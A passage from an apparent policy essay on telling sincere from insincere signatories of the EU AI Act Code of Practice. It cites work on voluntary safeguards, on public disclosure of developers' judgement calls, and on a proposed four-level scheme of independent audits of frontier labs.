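To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to know what labs did before signing. A lab that was already using outside evaluators in 2024 probably didn't start because of the Code. Many newer labs have hardly any earlier record to examine, which matters because Short and Toffel found that facilities with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments.

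A lab's disposition toward safety is easiest to see in what it does when the law doesn't require it to act. It could apply the same safeguards to models it sells only outside Europe, for example, or a small signatory could voluntarily apply the safety chapter to one of its models. Signatories' behavior would reveal even more if the EU weakened the Act, because labs that had signed only because of the fines would have less reason to keep following the code.

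Even a detailed record of conduct can leave motives unclear. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from British government testers before release, then promised a few days later to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Lena writes that either decision could have come from good faith, commercial judgement or outside pressure, and adds that a company can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little. Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the judgement calls developers have to make, such as when to stop testing, and require developers to explain each one. Companies could then no longer present these decisions as purely technical, and outsiders could compare them.

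Independent audits would help check the labs' own claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that published information alone can't justify trust in the most advanced developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential. They propose four levels of audit. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole.

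At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. That would come closest to separating sincere signatories from insincere ones, at least in what they say about their own work. Brundage and colleagues don't think the third and fourth levels are feasible yet. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, which include few of the newer labs.
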